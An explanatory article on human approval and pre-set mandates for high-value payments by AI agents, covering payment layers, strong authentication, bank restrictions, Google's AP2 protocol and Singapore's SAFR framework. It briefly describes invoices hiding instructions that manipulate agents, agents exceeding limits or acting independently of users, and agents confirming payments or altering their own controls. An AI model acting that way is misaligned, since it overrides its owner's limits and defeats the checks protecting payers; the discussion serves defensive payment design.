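# Human approval of high-value payments made by AI agents

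## How an AI agent makes a payment and where a person can approve it

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes steps towards a goal rather than only answering questions. Some agents can now spend money. An agent payment is one that an agent prepares or sends for a person or company, such as buying a coffee or settling a supplier's bill. AI models can misread documents and follow fraudulent instructions, so some designs include an approval gate, where the payment stops until a person accepts or rejects it. The gate matters most for high-value payments, which are those large enough, by the payer's standards, to justify a separate check.

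People disagree about how much protection human approval gives. Some think a person should approve every high-value payment, while others would replace most approvals with limits set in advance. Critics argue that approval shifts losses to customers without protecting them. Much of the disagreement is about what a person can see when approving a payment and how late in the process the approval comes.

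### One invoice, from email to bank

Suppose a homeowner in England receives a £12,000 invoice from a builder and tells a personal agent to pay it. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, divide such a payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent turns the request into a structured instruction. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules decide whether the instruction may go ahead. In the settlement layer, the payment system moves the money. They separate the layers because a language model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions, while a payment system has to behave predictably every time. (They offer this as a principle for design, and existing systems do not all follow it.)

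The agent starts by reading the invoice and extracting the sum, the due date and the builder's bank details. An approval step here would show the homeowner these details beside the invoice, giving her a fair chance of noticing if the agent has overlooked a deposit. She can also consider whether she owes the money at all, since the agent cannot tell from a PDF whether the builder finished the roof. An invoice is also a natural place to hide a deceptive prompt that manipulates the agent into misusing its tools. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, lists such prompts among the new security risks.

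Next the agent picks the payee. It may match the builder to an account that the homeowner has paid before, or create a new payee from the details on the invoice. A new payee carries more risk, because a criminal with access to the builder's email can send a copy of the invoice with a different account number. A gate at this point could show the name, the account number, any earlier payments to that account and the result of any check that the name and account match. It could not confirm that the builder supplied those details, so the homeowner would have to ring the builder to check, using a number that she did not get from the invoice.

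The agent then prepares the transfer, filling in the amount, the date and the account to debit. This is the obvious point to require a person's approval, and Freshfields describes payment models in which the customer checks and confirms the agent's proposed action before it goes ahead. The homeowner sees a draft showing £12,000, a name and a date. This summary is convenient, but it repeats any mistake the agent made in reading the invoice, and a person will find that mistake only by going back to the invoice.

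Before the bank acts, UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication (SCA), in which the payer normally proves their identity with two independent factors of different kinds: something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the rules add dynamic linking, which ties an authentication to one amount and one payee so that nobody can use it for another payment. The homeowner can therefore check the £12,000 and the payee in her bank's own app before approving. Because those details come from the bank, she can catch an agent whose summary differs from the instruction it submitted. Authentication only confirms who approved the payment, so a homeowner deceived by a fraudster can still authenticate.

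An agent cannot provide a fingerprint, and Freshfields notes that no current rule explicitly provides for authentication started by a non-human. One workaround is for the homeowner to complete strong customer authentication (SCA) once and for the agent to carry a token, limited in time and scope, as proof. She then no longer authenticates each payment. If the token covers a range of sums or payees, it also seems to weaken the link between authentication and a specific amount and payee that dynamic linking is meant to create.

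Finally, the bank sends the money. It may run its own fraud checks first, and if it holds the payment and calls the customer, that call is the last chance for a person to approve it. The settlement layer that Davidovic and Tourpe describe then carries out the instruction without changing or reinterpreting it. The homeowner gets a notification and can review the payment, but can no longer approve it.

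She could also have given permission before any invoice existed. A mandate is a recorded permission, given in advance, that states what an agent may pay for, to whom, up to what sum and until when. Some payment protocols turn mandates into digitally signed records that software can check before a payment goes through. Mandates vary widely in how much they leave to the agent. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes of a meeting that June, contrasts "if I board a train, pay for it", which leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, with "find me the best price", which leaves it nearly everything. Participants also raised the case of a customer who sets a maximum of £200 and an agent that finds the product for £202. A fixed rule in the authorisation layer would stop that payment. An agent that treats the limit as a preference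 might pay anyway, and merchants would then have to decide whether to deal with such agents.

### Whether the money can come back

If a problem is discovered after the payment, how much the homeowner loses depends on how she paid. If she paid by card, she can often dispute the payment with the bank that issued the card. Under the card networks' rules, that bank can reclaim the money from the merchant's bank in certain cases, such as when goods never arrive or the cardholder did not authorise the payment. She may still lose the dispute.

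An instant bank transfer reaches the other account within seconds. The sending bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the recipient may already have moved it, and an honest recipient who believes the money is due may refuse. A transfer on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, is usually even harder to undo because there may be no bank to ask. This matters particularly for agents. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable described stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency and move on blockchains, as the default way to settle agent payments under the new protocols.

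Some fraud victims get a refund even though nobody recovers the transfer. In the UK, Freshfields explains, the sending provider must in most cases reimburse a consumer tricked by a fraudster into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving providers split the cost equally. The builder's invoice would fall well under that cap. But the scheme covers only fraud, so if the agent pays a genuine builder £2,000 too much, the homeowner has to ask the builder for the money. The scheme's designers also didn't have agents in mind, and Freshfields treats it only as an analogy for how regulators might one day allocate losses from fraud in agent payments.

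The value of an approval gate therefore depends on the payment method. A customer who misses an error in a card payment at the gate may still be able to correct it when the statement arrives, but with an instant transfer, the check before sending is almost the only chance to deal with the error.

### The person as approver and as observer

The homeowner's involvement can range from doing nearly everything to doing nearly nothing. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes five roles for the human, ordered by increasing AI autonomy. The names refer to the person's role, so the "consultant" is a person whom the AI consults while it leads the work. Here is how each role applies to the builder's invoice.

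| The person's role | Division of work | The £12,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI helps on demand | The homeowner asks for a summary of the invoice, then makes the payment herself |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | They compare the invoice with the builder's quote and work out what is due |
| Consultant | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | The AI proposes paying from savings and asks whether she agrees |
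| Approver | The AI acts and the person signs off key steps | The AI prepares the transfer, which waits for her decision |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors | The AI sends the transfer and records it for her to review |

Approval gates are part of the approver's role, and Mills gives the example of an agent preparing a transfer for approval. Suppose the homeowner paid a £2,000 deposit in January and the builder forgot to deduct it from the bill. As approver, she gets a request on her phone for £12,000, opens the invoice, remembers the deposit and rejects the payment. The agent then asks the builder for a corrected bill, which delays the payment a little but saves her £2,000.

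As observer, she set up a mandate in the spring that let the agent pay this builder's invoices, up to £15,000 each, to a specified account until the end of June. The same faulty invoice arrives while she is on a flight. It is from the right builder, under the limit and within the dates, so the agent pays it, and she discovers the missing deposit in the log that evening. But the mandate would have stopped a forged invoice with a new account number, which a distracted approver might have approved.

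Mills says consent becomes more continuous and conditional when people set boundaries in advance instead of approving each step. The observer consented months before there was an invoice to look at. Mills therefore associates this role with deeper problems of accountability and redress, and does not expect many parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

Real products combine these roles. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, has an "AI Wallet" in which users manage an agent's tasks before and during checkout and review the spending afterwards, according to Electronic Payments International. Roles can also be combined through approval by exception, where payments within set limits go through and a person decides whether to approve the rest. The homeowner might observe payments to the builder's usual account but decide whether to approve any payment to a new one.

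### Consumers and companies

The homeowner is a consumer who approves a payment prepared by her personal agent. She is spending her own money, probably gets few requests of this size, and knows things about the job that aren't in any document. She may also be busy, unused to checking invoices and deciding alone. Her bank may provide the agent. The Paypers' *Starling Bank rolls out agentic AI financial assistant in the UK* reports that in March 2026 the bank began offering personal customers an assistant that can organise bill payments and set up automatic transfers into savings.

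Suppose the builder sends the same invoice to a property company. The company's agent collects the invoice, matches it to an order and adds the payment to a list, and an employee in the accounts department approves the payments on the list. The employee has evidence that the homeowner lacks, such as a purchase order and the supplier's payment history, and a colleague may also have to sign. But the employee may never have seen the roof, is spending the employer's money, and sees the £12,000 as one line among many. The legal background also differs, as participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable expected contracts to largely determine how losses are divided between businesses. Several of them wanted more thought about company payments, because most of the discussion so far has concerned consumers.

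Company agents also have to deal with other companies' systems. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reports that Billtrust, which handles incoming payments for suppliers, verifies the agent of BILL, a bill-payment company, before letting it into a supplier portal. This confirms whose agent it is, but someone at the paying company still has to check that the invoice is correct. Demand is modest so far. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses that PYMNTS cites, 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills, and 21% wanted it to pay bills.

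### What makes a payment high-value

No common legal threshold defines a high-value payment. Mills expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high-value or material to the customer's outcome, but attaches no figure to "high-value". Leaving it open makes sense because the builder's invoice might take most of a household's savings but be a minor expense for a large property company.

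The chance of recovering the money matters as much as how much money the payer has. Suppose, for illustration, that disputes over wrong card payments succeed four times in five, and attempts to recall wrong instant transfers succeed one time in ten. A wrong card payment of £5,000 then costs £1,000 on average, and a wrong transfer of £1,500 costs £1,350. A rule that sends every payment above £2,000 to a person would catch the card payment but miss the transfer, even though the transfer costs more on average.

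A threshold for single payments also does little to limit the total. Four stage payments of £3,000 to the builder add up to the same £12,000, but none would need approval if the threshold were £5,000. One response is to cap the whole budget. Freshfields describes "AI wallets" that the customer funds beforehand and an agent can spend from without separate approvals until the money runs out. The balance limits the possible loss, and a sensible balance again depends on what the customer can afford to lose.

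### Agent payments in use in late 2026

The largest reported numbers come from China and involve small purchases. Alipay announced more than 120 million transactions through its AI Pay service in a single week of February 2026, when customers were using it for things like bubble tea, coffee and cinema tickets (Web in Travel, *Ant Group’s Alipay AI Pay and AI Health App AQ surpass 100M*). finews.asia's *Alipay Pushes Deeper Into AI Commerce With New Payment Infrastructure* later put the running total at around 300 million, so that holiday surge accounted for about two-fifths of it. Results elsewhere are more mixed. OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people buy from merchants inside ChatGPT, after what Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) calls lackluster results, and has since withdrawn it. Companies are still running trials, such as Visa's pilot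 with BILL and Billtrust (PYMNTS, *Visa Launches Agentic Payments Pilot With BILL and Billtrust*, 2026) and a blockchain test by Hyundai Card and JPMorgan (PYMNTS, *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan Test AI Agents’ Payments Abilities*, 2026). An American homeowner might never be asked to approve an agent's payment, because four large US financial firms do not let outside agents move customers' money at all (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

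## The view that a person should approve every high-value payment

In October 2026, Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, told CNBC that he wanted "a human in the loop" to approve any payment that leaves a customer's account (Sunil, 2026, *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*). Taken literally, his rule covers a coffee as well as a £12,000 invoice. A milder version requires approval only for high-value payments, partly because people stop reading requests when they get too many, a problem called approval fatigue.

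### Four arguments for approval

A large transfer may be impossible to recover, while checking it takes a few minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent payment in 500 is wrong, that the homeowner would stop half of the wrong ones, and that a wrong transfer has a one-in-ten chance of being recovered. Asking her about a £12,000 transfer is then worth £12,000 × 1/500 × 1/2 × 9/10, or £10.80 on average. For a £4 coffee, the same calculation gives about a third of a penny. Checking the transfer is worth more to her than this average, since losing £12,000 might leave her unable to pay the mortgage. Recovery also depends on knowing where the money went. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is working with agent providers to prevent cases in which customers cannot trace funds that an agent has moved.

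Another argument is that only the payer knows what she intended. The homeowner may have agreed with the builder in person to hold back £1,000 until he fixes a gutter. An agent that had read all her emails would still pay in full, correctly following its instructions. Savings are a harder case. Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that AI assistants could move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, when the average US checking account pays 0.1%. Most customers who ask an agent for a better return would welcome that. But if the new account requires notice for withdrawals, a customer who needs the money on Friday to buy a house could lose the house, and she may never have told the agent about the purchase.

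Agents also make mistakes that have nothing to do with unspoken wishes. An agent might treat a quote as an invoice, or pay a bill twice because it arrived by email and by post. It might also obey instructions hidden in a document it was only supposed to read. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of AI safety research priorities, calls for research on defences against such instructions and includes human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Human approval is useful here because the hidden instructions target the model. White text on a white page can't trick a homeowner who doesn't see it, but she still has to notice if it has led the agent to change the account number.

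It is unclear how often agents exceed their instructions in real bank accounts. Sunil cites an Axios report that large US banks had detected agents attempting actions that seemed independent of what their users wanted. But Axios relied on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told a newspaper that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

Finally, naming an approver makes someone answerable for the payment. If it goes wrong, an investigator can ask the approver what she saw and why she accepted it. An employee who expects that question and could lose her job has a reason to open the invoice that an AI model lacks. *划清界限* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, reports a related concern from Rick Wurster, the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab. He said his firm blocks outside agents because neither the customer nor the firm controls them and nobody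 has settled who is responsible when something goes wrong. Naming an approver would show who accepted the payment, but it would not by itself settle who should bear the loss.

### The older practice of maker and checker

Banks required a second person to approve payments long before they had AI. Under the maker-checker rule, also called the four-eyes principle, one employee enters a payment and a different employee releases it. The payment system prevents one login from doing both. In a stricter version, the checker retypes the amount and account number from the original document without seeing the first entry, and the system compares the two entries.

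The rule guards against slips, such as an extra zero or two swapped digits in an account number. It also guards against theft by an employee working alone, who might pay an invented supplier or replace a real supplier's account number with their own. With a checker, the thief needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves payments without looking. The rule offers much less protection against a forged invoice that deceives both employees. Adding people also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a mistake. In 2020, several people at Citigroup approved a huge mistaken payment.

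The benefit depends on the checker working from separate evidence. If makers get one payment in 500 wrong and checkers catch four errors in five, one payment in 2,500 goes out wrong. But a checker who looks only at the maker's entry will catch far fewer errors, because the entry can look correct even when the number is wrong. The same applies to a homeowner who reads the agent's summary and never opens the invoice.

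An approval gate makes the agent the maker and a person the checker. In a company, this can undo the protection against theft. An employee who tells the agent to pay an invented supplier, and then approves the payment, has done both jobs alone, even though the log lists an agent as the maker and a person as the checker. To keep the protection, the company has to stop whoever instructs the agent from approving the resulting payment. The homeowner doesn't have this problem, because she has no reason to steal from herself. She used to check transfers she had typed herself, and now she checks a draft the agent wrote.

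### What the banks said in October 2026

Moynihan gave his interview in the same week that four large US financial firms announced restrictions on outside agents. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had told analysts the day before that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'*. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that Wurster described Schwab's restrictions on an earnings call on 15 October. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Необхідні обмеження* (2026) that Wurster considers it too risky to make financial decisions without human approval.

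| Firm | What it restricts | What it still allows | Position on human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Outside agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Data sharing that the customer authorises through open banking providers | Its statement concerns access only |
| Citigroup | Outside agents that log in or transact on its digital platforms | Read-only access through approved providers | Its statement concerns access only |
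| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits, while it works out who is liable | Data sharing that the customer can revoke | Moynihan wants a person to authorise money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised logins, and transfers by connected AI models | Balances, research and some trading through a connection that Schwab controls | Wurster considers financial decisions without it too risky |

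Banning outside agents is different from requiring approval. Suppose the homeowner banked with JPMorgan and wanted Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, to prepare the builder's payment for her to approve. An approval rule would allow that, but JPMorgan's ban would prevent Muse from logging in. The ban also does not determine whether the bank's own tools need her approval before they move money.

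The two rules deal with different dangers. An Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password. Bank of America warns on its website that customers who share a login usually can't choose how much a service sees, and that a security breach at the service could expose the login. Approving each payment would not fix either problem. An agent with the login might also be able to press the confirm button itself, and the bank would then record an approval that no person gave. A bank that wants approvals to come from a person therefore has a reason to stop agents from using customers' logins.

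The banks also have money at stake. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. Banning agents protects those deposits better than an approval rule would, because a customer whose agent finds an account paying 4% will probably approve the transfer. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash and Schwab is introducing its own assistant, according to PYMNTS. The security concerns may still be sincere, but the bans are weak evidence that bankers think human approval works.

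JPMorgan doesn't seem to oppose agent payments in general either. In November it was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). By early December it was reportedly in talks with technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026), which cites The Information. It appears to object mainly to agents that gain access without an agreement with the bank.

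### Approval as a stage on the way to trust

The card networks favour human approval too, but they expect customers to need less of it over time. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, argues in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (2026) that consumers must experience reliable purchases with a human in the loop before they move to fully autonomous ones. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, similarly thinks that people gain confidence in agents by using them, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

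Visa and Mastercard would both profit from this approach because they earn fees on card payments. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of customers' chosen cards. Forestell's article cites a survey that Visa commissioned and ends by promoting Visa as the company to close the "trust gap".

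Experience is a more plausible basis for trusting an agent with sofas and groceries than with rare, large payments. If an agent makes 200 purchases without a mistake, the homeowner can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1.5%. But a 1.5% error rate on £12,000 transfers would mean an average loss of £180 per transfer before any recovery. The estimate also applies only if the transfer resembles the purchases, and buying groceries from a familiar shop gives an agent little practice at spotting a forged invoice.

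### How AI developers' own agents handle payments

OpenAI set an early pattern with Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025 and later retired. Operator's system card, a document describing a model's risks and safeguards, set out several levels of control. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user before consequential steps, such as completing a purchase, and to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers. On certain sensitive sites, such as email, the user had to keep watching, and Operator paused if the user left the page.

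These rules depended more on the type of action than on the sum. On a literal reading, Operator could have bought £12,000 of roof tiles after one confirmation but could not have sent £20 to a neighbour. The rules also relied on the model to trigger the confirmation. A model that failed to recognise a step as a purchase, or that was following a hidden instruction, might have skipped it. An approval check in the bank's software blocks an unapproved payment whatever the model does.

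By late 2026, practice varied more. Forestell reports that the vast majority of agent shopping services still keep a human in the loop, although trials with more autonomy are gaining momentum. Muse can send emails and book travel, but Hong describes its financial features as guidance based on account data that users share through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard for how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. That permission could mean approval of a single payment or a broad mandate.

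Firms that allow outside AI models have made different choices about approval. Scalable Capital, a German bank, connected ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform in August 2026. Hong reports that users had to approve trades and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. Schwab began its trial with a single AI model, which it also bars from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). By contrast, Robinhood, an American brokerage, announced in May that customers could connect agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval of each transaction, Cohen reports. Robinhood's choice is easier to defend for card purchases than it would be for transfers, because customers can dispute a card payment.

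### Objections, and how supporters reply

Someone who accepts that large transfers are hard to recover might prefer to make them easier to recover instead of requiring approval. For example, a bank could hold every large payment to a new payee for 24 hours, leaving time to cancel it. Supporters of approval can reply that a hold only helps if somebody looks at the payment before the hold ends. If the bank notifies the homeowner and she is on a flight, the money leaves anyway, whereas an approval requirement would keep it in her account until she answers. A genuine payment could miss its deadline as a result, but for a £12,000 bill from a builder, waiting a day is usually a much smaller problem than losing the money.

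The person approving a payment often knows very little about it, which weakens the argument about intention. The accounts employee at the property company has never seen the roof, and the homeowner may have forgotten the deposit she paid in January. She might have expressed her wishes more carefully by writing a mandate at her desk than by tapping her phone in a queue. Supporters can concede part of this. A company could send the request to the manager who ordered the work, and the screen could list earlier payments to the same builder. But nobody writing a mandate in the spring can foresee every reason to withhold a payment in June, such as a gutter that breaks in the meantime.

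Critics also doubt that people will catch what the agent misses. A forged invoice that fools a model may also fool a tired homeowner, and she may trust the agent's summary more than she should. Supporters reply that she doesn't have to be more accurate than the agent, as long as she makes different mistakes. She can ring the builder on a number she already has, and she may remember that he banks somewhere else. This argument is weak if people rarely do these things, and how often they do is an empirical question. It also gets weaker as models improve, because they leave fewer errors to catch. Better models would weaken the argument about intention much less, because the homeowner would still have reasons she had told nobody.

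One objection to naming an approver is that this person may become a scapegoat. An employee with 80 payments to release before lunch can be held responsible for a decision that the agent effectively made, and a customer who approves a payment may find it harder to get a refund. Supporters can answer that responsibility should match what the approver could see and do. A log could record which documents were on the screen and how long the approver had to read them, so that an investigator can tell whether she was careless or had no real chance to check the payment. Her approval also need not excuse the developer whose agent misread the invoice. Bank of America, whose chief executive wants a person to authorise payments, is also working with agent developers on rules for who is liable.

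## The view that limits set in advance should replace most approvals

Suppose the homeowner's agent makes 60 payments a month, mostly for groceries, train tickets and bills. Making them herself would take three minutes each, or three hours a month. If the agent prepares every payment and she spends a minute and a half checking each one, she saves half of that time, but she saves nothing if each check takes three minutes. So an agent that asks for approval of every payment is useful only if its owner checks quickly. Singh (2026), in *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance*, calls an agent that needs a human signature for every action "a very expensive keystroke assistant". Singh runs a company that deploys AI agents for large firms and so has an interest in making this argument, but the calculation above doesn't depend on Singh's opinion.

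Supporters of limits want the account holder to decide once, in advance, which payments an agent may make. She uses last year's bank statements to work out whom she pays and how much, then writes a mandate. Software checks every payment against it, and the sixtieth check is as strict as the first. She also makes her decisions before a seller or a fraudster is hurrying her.

Speed gives companies another reason to prefer limits. Agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance*. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recognises in a report that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions does not scale, according to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*. Davidovic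 and Tourpe point out that holding a payment for approval may leave a company short of cash, or make its hedges (trades that offset a risk) less effective.

Supporters usually propose approval by exception, which sends a person only the payments outside the limits. Few would abolish approval altogether. Davidovic and Tourpe, who set out much of the case for mandates, still want a person to approve high-value and high-risk payments, but they don't consider this sufficient on its own, especially when many failures occur together and there is little time to react.

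### What a mandate contains

The homeowner's spring mandate capped each of the builder's invoices at £15,000 but set no limit on the total. Four invoices of £15,000 would have cost her £60,000 without breaking its terms. A fuller mandate has at least five fields: the payee or category, the amount per payment, the cumulative amount, the expiry date and a way to revoke it.

The payee field is strictest when it contains an account number. A payment requested by a forged invoice with a new number then fails, even if the agent believes the invoice. A category such as "building supplies" avoids the need to list every shop in advance, but it also allows payments to a fraudster who has registered as a building supplier. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* gives an example near the strict end, in which a customer tells an agent to buy a particular model of trainers from one shop when it is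 released, if the price is under €250.

The limit on each payment would catch a £12,000 invoice that the agent misread as £120,000, but not a £12,000 invoice that should have been for £10,000.

The cumulative limit caps total spending over a day, a month or the life of the mandate. A party that sees every payment, such as the bank or the wallet provider, has to keep count, because a shop knows only what the customer spent there. Davidovic and Tourpe describe technical standards for blockchain wallets under which the wallet itself enforces limits on spending, on who can be paid and on how fast money moves.

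An expiry date ends permissions that people forget to revoke. The agent has no reason to pay a roofer in October if he finished the work in June.

Revocation lets the homeowner cancel the mandate early, for example after a dispute with the builder. It works only if the bank checks the mandate's current status before each payment. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, lists payments to an account after revocation among failures that can happen even when other checks pass. Davidovic and Tourpe also want emergency stops that can halt agents more widely, but they warn that attackers could trigger a badly designed one to block legitimate payments.

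Some products offer a few of these fields. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", due the following month. Customers will be able to use them to set spending limits and require approval before an agent completes a purchase. Cross also reports that FIS, a payments processor, is backing virtual cards for agents with spending limits and lists of permitted merchants.

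In a company, someone also has to show who granted the mandate and whether they had the power to do so. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials" that an agent could present to prove its identity, organisation and authority. The company also has to keep the agent from changing its own limits. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payment systems can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity". According to Clifford Chance, no legally recognised framework yet exists for delegating payment authority to software that is not a legal person.

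### Buying a roof window through Google's protocol

A shop that has never dealt with the homeowner's agent needs some way to check her mandate, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to provide it. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. According to AP2's project page, working groups at FIDO, an industry body that writes authentication standards, will continue standardising it.

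The launch version had separate mandates for the customer's intent, the basket and the payment. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates, a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each mandate is digitally signed, so the recipient can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

Besides the agent, the protocol involves the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider (the bank or wallet that supplies the means of payment) and a "trusted surface", a screen where the customer gives consent. The designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, so they require the trusted surface and every check of a mandate to run on ordinary, predictable code with no language model.

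Suppose the homeowner is at her phone and wants a roof window that costs £900. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps for a purchase with the person present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. They are tied to the checkout by a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
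3. The trusted surface shows her what she is about to approve. She confirms with, say, a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with her digital key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
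6. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. It then issues a signed receipt for the payment, and the merchant issues one for the purchase.

If the agent swaps the window for a more expensive one after she approves, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the purchase. Dynamic linking ties her authentication to an amount and a payee, and AP2 also ties it to the goods. According to the specification, though, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose when the person is present.

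The protocol matters more when she is absent. Suppose she is about to board a flight and wants the window if either of two shops cuts the price below £850 by Friday. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain these conditions instead of a finished basket. She reads and approves the conditions on the trusted surface, which then signs the mandates with her key. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent that copied them could not use them. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

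On Wednesday one merchant drops the price to £840. The merchant signs a checkout, and the agent writes "closed" mandates for that exact basket, signs them with its own key, and presents them with the open mandates. The credential provider checks the payment against her payment conditions, and the merchant checks the basket against her shopping conditions.

| | Person present | Person absent |
|---|---|---|
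| What she approves | One finished basket and its payment | Conditions that a later basket and payment must meet |
| What her key signs | The closed mandates | The open mandates |
| What the agent's key signs | Neither mandate | The closed mandates |
| What the merchant can verify | She approved this basket | The basket meets her conditions, and the agent she authorised chose it |
| What the credential provider can verify | She approved this payment | The payment meets her conditions, and the agent she authorised requested it |

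AP2 also has a form of approval by exception. The merchant can return an error when a condition is unresolved, for example if she asked for a white frame and the shop lists only "ivory". She must then come back to approve or reject the finished basket herself.

AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign in the customer's place, if the merchant and the credential provider trust that company. A valid signature then means only that the company vouches for the customer's consent, and the bank has no separate proof from her. The specification also forbids an agent to use one open mandate for several purchases, but that rule relies on the agent to comply, and the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. A cautious credential provider would keep its own record of used mandates.

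AP2 suits shops better than builders, because it relies on a signed checkout and builders may bill by emailed PDF instead. It also has rivals. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard agreed in September 2026 to make three competing protocols work together, but they gave no technical specifications or timetable (Vaughn, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*).

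### Why the agent should not enforce its own limits

Telling an agent "never spend more than £850" would be much simpler than requiring signatures, but Davidovic and Tourpe explain that it is not enough, even if a developer also lowers the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much its answers vary. A lower temperature makes the model more predictable, but nobody can guarantee that it will make the same decision every time, or treat its reasoning as a legal rule.

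This is why their three-layer framework leaves the decision to fixed rules in the authorisation layer, where they also place AP2. If the agent proposes a window at £870, the rules reject the instruction or send it back for revision, and the agent can look for a cheaper one. Neither the agent's arguments nor instructions a fraudster has hidden in a web page can override the limit.

This design still relies on human judgement because, as Davidovic and Tourpe note, thresholds and lists of forbidden payees reflect human choices. The software applies those choices the same way each time, but the framework cannot determine whether the homeowner's £850 was a sensible figure.

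### A treasury payment under SAFR

Singapore has a more detailed scheme for the authorisation layer inside a financial firm. In July 2026 MAS published the non-binding *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it developed with eight companies. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists HSBC, Visa and JPMorgan among them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

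The system gives each proposed action one of four outcomes, which the paper calls auto-execute, observe (execute and flag for review), escalate (pause for a person) and deny, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI*.

Suppose the property company's bank runs a treasury agent for it. The agent works out that a subsidiary will be £180,000 short on Friday, when it has to pay contractors, and proposes a transfer from the parent company's account. It submits a record of the proposed transfer, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. The system confirms that the agent is registered, then retrieves the rules that apply, which can come from the bank's policies, regulation and the customer's mandate. The mandate allows transfers of up to £500,000 a day between listed group accounts.

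Next the system chooses an outcome. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists the paper's five factors for this choice: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. The £180,000 transfer is within the mandate, and the parent can probably get the money back because the group controls both accounts. But the sum is larger than normal, so the system sends the money and flags the transfer for the company's treasurer, who reviews it that afternoon.

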